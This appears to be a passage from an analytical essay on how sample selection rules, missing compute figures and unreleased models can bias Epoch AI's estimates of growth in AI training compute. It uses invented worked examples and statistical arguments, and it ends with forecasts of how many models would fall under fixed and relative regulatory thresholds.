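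An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the whole frontier by date instead of sorting models by type. It found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Its data went back to December 2021 and was highly uncertain before 2023.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four ways of choosing the data points: record-setting models, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two daily series built from the records. One daily series connected the records with straight lines so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held under all four methods. Three of the four capability measures, including the ECI, showed an acceleration, but several curves fitted each of them well enough that Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

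## Why does a selection rule change the fitted rate, and which models are missing?

Selection rules can give different growth rates even when every compute figure is exact. Suppose that one large model and then one small model come out each year from 2020 to 2024. The invented figures below give the log10 of their training compute, so 23.5 means 10^23.5 FLOP:

| Year | Large model | Small model |
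|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| 2021 | 23.8 | 22.5 |
| 2022 | 24.4 | 23.0 |
| 2023 | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| 2024 | 25.7 | 24.0 |

If both of a year's models have the same date in the fit, four rules give four growth rates:

| Rule | Models kept | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 3.5x/year |
| Record-setting models | 5 | 3.9x/year |
| At least 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 2.3x/year |
| Running top 2 | 6 | 5.8x/year |

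Compute grows by 3.9x/year among the large models and 3.2x/year among the small ones. The fit to all ten models falls between those rates. The record-setting models are the five large ones, so selecting them gives 3.9x/year. The 10^23 FLOP threshold gives a lower rate than either group's, and the running top 2 gives a higher rate than either.

### Thresholds that remove early models

The threshold removes the small models of 2020 and 2021 but keeps those of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Because small models remain only in the later years, they lower the late end of the fitted line but not the early end, which makes the line too flat.

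Statisticians call this truncation: whether a model enters the sample depends on its compute, which is also what the line is supposed to describe. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), a standard reference in econometrics, treats this kind of bias as the result of leaving a variable out of the regression. Suppose log10(C) is normally distributed around a rising line a + b·t with standard deviation s, and the sample keeps only models above a threshold c. The average of the models kept is then:

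a + b·t + s·λ(z), where z = (c − a − b·t)/s

Here λ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z divided by the area to the right of z. It is large in early years, when only exceptional models pass the threshold, and shrinks as typical models catch up. A straight-line fit has no such term, so the shrinkage lowers the fitted growth rate. When the typical model just reaches the threshold, the average of the selected models rises at only 36% of the true slope, so true growth of 5x/year would look like 1.8x/year.

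### Rankings that start empty

The running top 2 overstates the growth rate because it includes one small model from 2020. That model qualifies because only one other model exists at that point. No later small model qualifies, so the fitted line starts low and is steeper as a result. If the ranking had already included one 2019 model at 10^23 FLOP, the small 2020 model would not have qualified and the growth rate would be 3.9x/year.

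Whether this happens in Epoch's data depends on the order in which Epoch ranks and filters models. To compare China with the rest of the world, Epoch ranked all models first and then filtered by date, so older models already filled the ranking. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* selected language models first and then took the top 5, which leaves the ranking nearly empty at the start. The 2024 report does not state which order Epoch used for its top-10 trend since 2010.

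For that trend, the order probably matters little. In the 2022 paper, the line for older models ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and the first five models that Epoch AI lists for 2010 used between 3.5 × 10^14 and 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP. They would probably have made the top 10 even if older models had filled it. The top 10 was also easy to enter, because the 2022 dataset had only 19 models from before 2010 in its fit, and a top 10 would include more than half of them.

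Varying N is another way to check for the start-up effect. In the invented example, the growth rate rises from 3.9x/year for the top 1 to 5.8x for the top 2 and 6.4x for the top 3, because a larger N includes more small early models. In Epoch's data, the rate hardly changes between the top 5 and the top 20, which suggests that the effect is small there.

A selection rule that let in smaller models in the early years could still explain part of the slowdown that Epoch AI found around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests instead that early experiments used little of the available compute, so developers could scale up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, when they began to need large dedicated clusters. Both causes would produce steep early growth, so the shape of the trend is not enough to tell them apart.

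### More releases raise the maximum

The largest of many models tends to be larger than the largest of a few, even if the typical model is no bigger. For n models drawn from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is:

m + s·e(n)

m is the mean, s is the standard deviation, and e(n) is about 1.54 for 10 models and 2.51 for 100. If releases grow from 10 to 100 a year over ten years and s stays at 1 OOM, the expected largest model gains 0.97 OOM relative to the average. This multiplies the largest model's yearly growth factor by about 1.25.

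The number of real releases has grown in much the same way. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the number of notable models with known compute has grown by about 18% a year since 2010, or tenfold in 14 years. Real models are also more widely spread around the trend line than those in the example. Epoch AI's 2024 fit for notable models had a mean squared error of 3.27, so models typically lie about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the line.

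With that spread, a tenfold rise over 14 years would multiply the growth rate at the top by about 1.3. Epoch's rates, 4.1x per year for notable models and 5.3x per year for the top 10, also differ by a factor of 1.3. The match is partly luck, since real compute is not normally distributed and a running top 10 is not a yearly maximum. But the calculation shows that the frontier could grow faster than the field without any change in how developers choose the size of their models.

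The effect requires more models to exist, not just more models in the database. If Epoch adds small models it had missed, the maximum stays the same and the average falls.

### Biases that the 2022 paper predicted

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that a larger dataset would contain more little-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that use little compute. If these papers were spread evenly over time, they would lower the fitted trend line without changing its slope. But recent papers are easier to find than old ones, so the researchers expected the measured growth rate before 2010 to be slightly lower. For recent years they expected a higher rate, because compute seemed to be rising faster among smaller models than among the largest.

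By 2024, Epoch had more than three times as many estimates for the years since 2010, and the rate for notable models had fallen from 4.4x to 4.1x per year. This is the opposite of the prediction, but each rate lies within the other's confidence interval, and the later fit also covers two more years. With 428 models, the rate rose back to 4.4x or 4.7x. A better test would fit the enlarged dataset only up to February 2022. All these fits start in 2010, so they cannot test the prediction about earlier years.

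The authors also warned that their dataset favoured large, recent models, and thought that this made their doubling times too long. That would happen only if the large models were spread over the period and grew slowly, because adding large models only at the recent end of a trend line makes it steeper and so shortens the doubling time. The effect appears in their data from 2016, where including large-scale models lengthened the doubling time from 5.9 to 6.7 months. Over the whole period since 2010, the doubling time was 5.6 months with or without them.

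The cost test in Epoch's current criteria favours large models more directly, because cost is roughly compute multiplied by the price of compute. The $1 million minimum works much like a compute threshold that rises only as compute gets cheaper. The 1% clause corresponds to roughly 1% of the compute used in the most expensive run.

The cost test also changes when models enter the sample. Epoch AI points out that the largest models usually qualify at once, while a small model may have to wait for citations or users. Until the small models qualify, recent years look more compute-intensive than they were, which makes the trend too steep. Epoch's counts of notable models fit this explanation. The number with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. In a copy of the database from a year earlier, the fall in notable models started in an earlier year.

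### How a median became a frontier trend

A change in the mix of models can move a median even more than it moves a fitted line. If one year has six models at 10^22 FLOP and five at 10^25, the median is 10^22. If the next year has five models at 10^22 and six at 10^25, the median rises a thousandfold, although the largest models are no larger than before.

According to a chart caption in DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, a repackaged copy of Epoch's data, the median notable model's compute rose about 44-fold from 2023 to 2024. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported that frontier compute grew about 44x per year from 2023 to 2026 and attributed the figure to Epoch. Both pages also give a rate of 3.8x per year for 2010 to 2022, so Tech Jacks Solutions probably took its 44x figure from DataHub's caption.

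If training compute grew 44x per year for three years, it would increase about 85,000-fold. Starting from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, it would reach about 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP by March 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as Grok 4.

### Models without a compute figure

Epoch AI also leaves models out of its trends when it cannot estimate their compute. It counted 70 notable models from 2023 that involved a new training run, but knew the compute of only 44. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate.

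These gaps are unlikely to be random. Sevilla and colleagues warned in 2022 that their data was biased towards systems described in academic papers over closed commercial ones, and Epoch has since found that frontier developers are publishing fewer training details.

A running top N is especially sensitive to missing large models, because smaller ones take their places. If the developers of the large 2023 and 2024 models in the invented example disclosed nothing, the small 2024 model would enter the top 2, and the growth rate would fall from 5.8x to 2.2x per year.

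Something similar may be happening at the real frontier. In July 2026 or later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If nobody had trained a larger model by July 2026, average growth in record training compute since GPT-3 would have dropped from 4.3x to about 3.4x per year. At 5x per year, a model released in July 2026 would have used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times as much as Grok 4.

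There is good evidence that growth really did pause in 2025. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of that year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve users and run experiments.

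OpenAI could also improve its models with less compute by training existing ones to reason. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. However, the compute used in later training was rising quickly, so a pause in pretraining growth need not mean an equal pause in the growth of total training compute.

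The supply of chips also makes a slowdown plausible. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in compute capacity at 2.6x in a year. To keep growing by 5x/year, the largest training run would have to take a bigger share of capacity, last longer or use chips more efficiently, by a combined factor of almost two every year.

The main evidence that data are missing is that developers disclose less than they used to. Models also kept setting records on Epoch's capabilities index until at least June 2026, while the compute record did not rise. Better training methods could explain this just as well as undisclosed compute.

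A year of slow growth is not unusual, either. Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and the first model that Epoch put above 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025. The record for known training compute therefore no more than doubled in the roughly 14 months before Grok 3, yet the longer trend continued. The evidence for a real pause is strongest for 2025. Missing data becomes a more likely explanation for 2026, after another year of chip purchases.

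### Unreleased models

Epoch AI ranks models at release, so its trends also leave out models that developers keep private. In May 2025, Epoch thought the public would probably know about the largest models at any given time, though perhaps not about smaller ones. If a developer is holding back a model trained with more compute than any released model, the public frontier is lower than the real one.

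Delays before release affect the fitted growth rate only if they get longer or shorter over time. If every model came out six months after training, the line would move six months to the right and keep its slope. If the delay grew by one month every year, true growth of 5x/year would look like 4.4x/year.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI compared models above a fixed compute threshold with models near the largest run, meaning those that used more than 10% of that run's compute. It projected the compute of the largest run and the total number of notable models for each year. It then drew models at random from the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest run, adjusted for the expected number of models near that run.

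| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP, total by 2030 | Notable models near the largest run, released in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 61 | 3 |
| Median | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | 528 | 56 |

In the median scenario, the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 by 2026 to 235 by 2030, while the yearly number of models with training compute near that of the largest run grows by only 11% a year. A regulator using a fixed threshold, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, would therefore have to oversee far more models over time or keep raising the threshold.

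Epoch tested a simpler version of the method on past data. Forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four thresholds when based on data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when based on data up to 2019. The forecasts cover only notable models that the public knows about. Epoch thinks the true number of models well below the frontier could easily be four times as high.

Setting a threshold as a fraction of the largest training run requires knowing how large that run was. If Grok 4 is the largest, a 10% threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer had secretly trained a model with five times as much compute as Grok 4, the correct threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and some models that seemed close to the frontier would fall below it.
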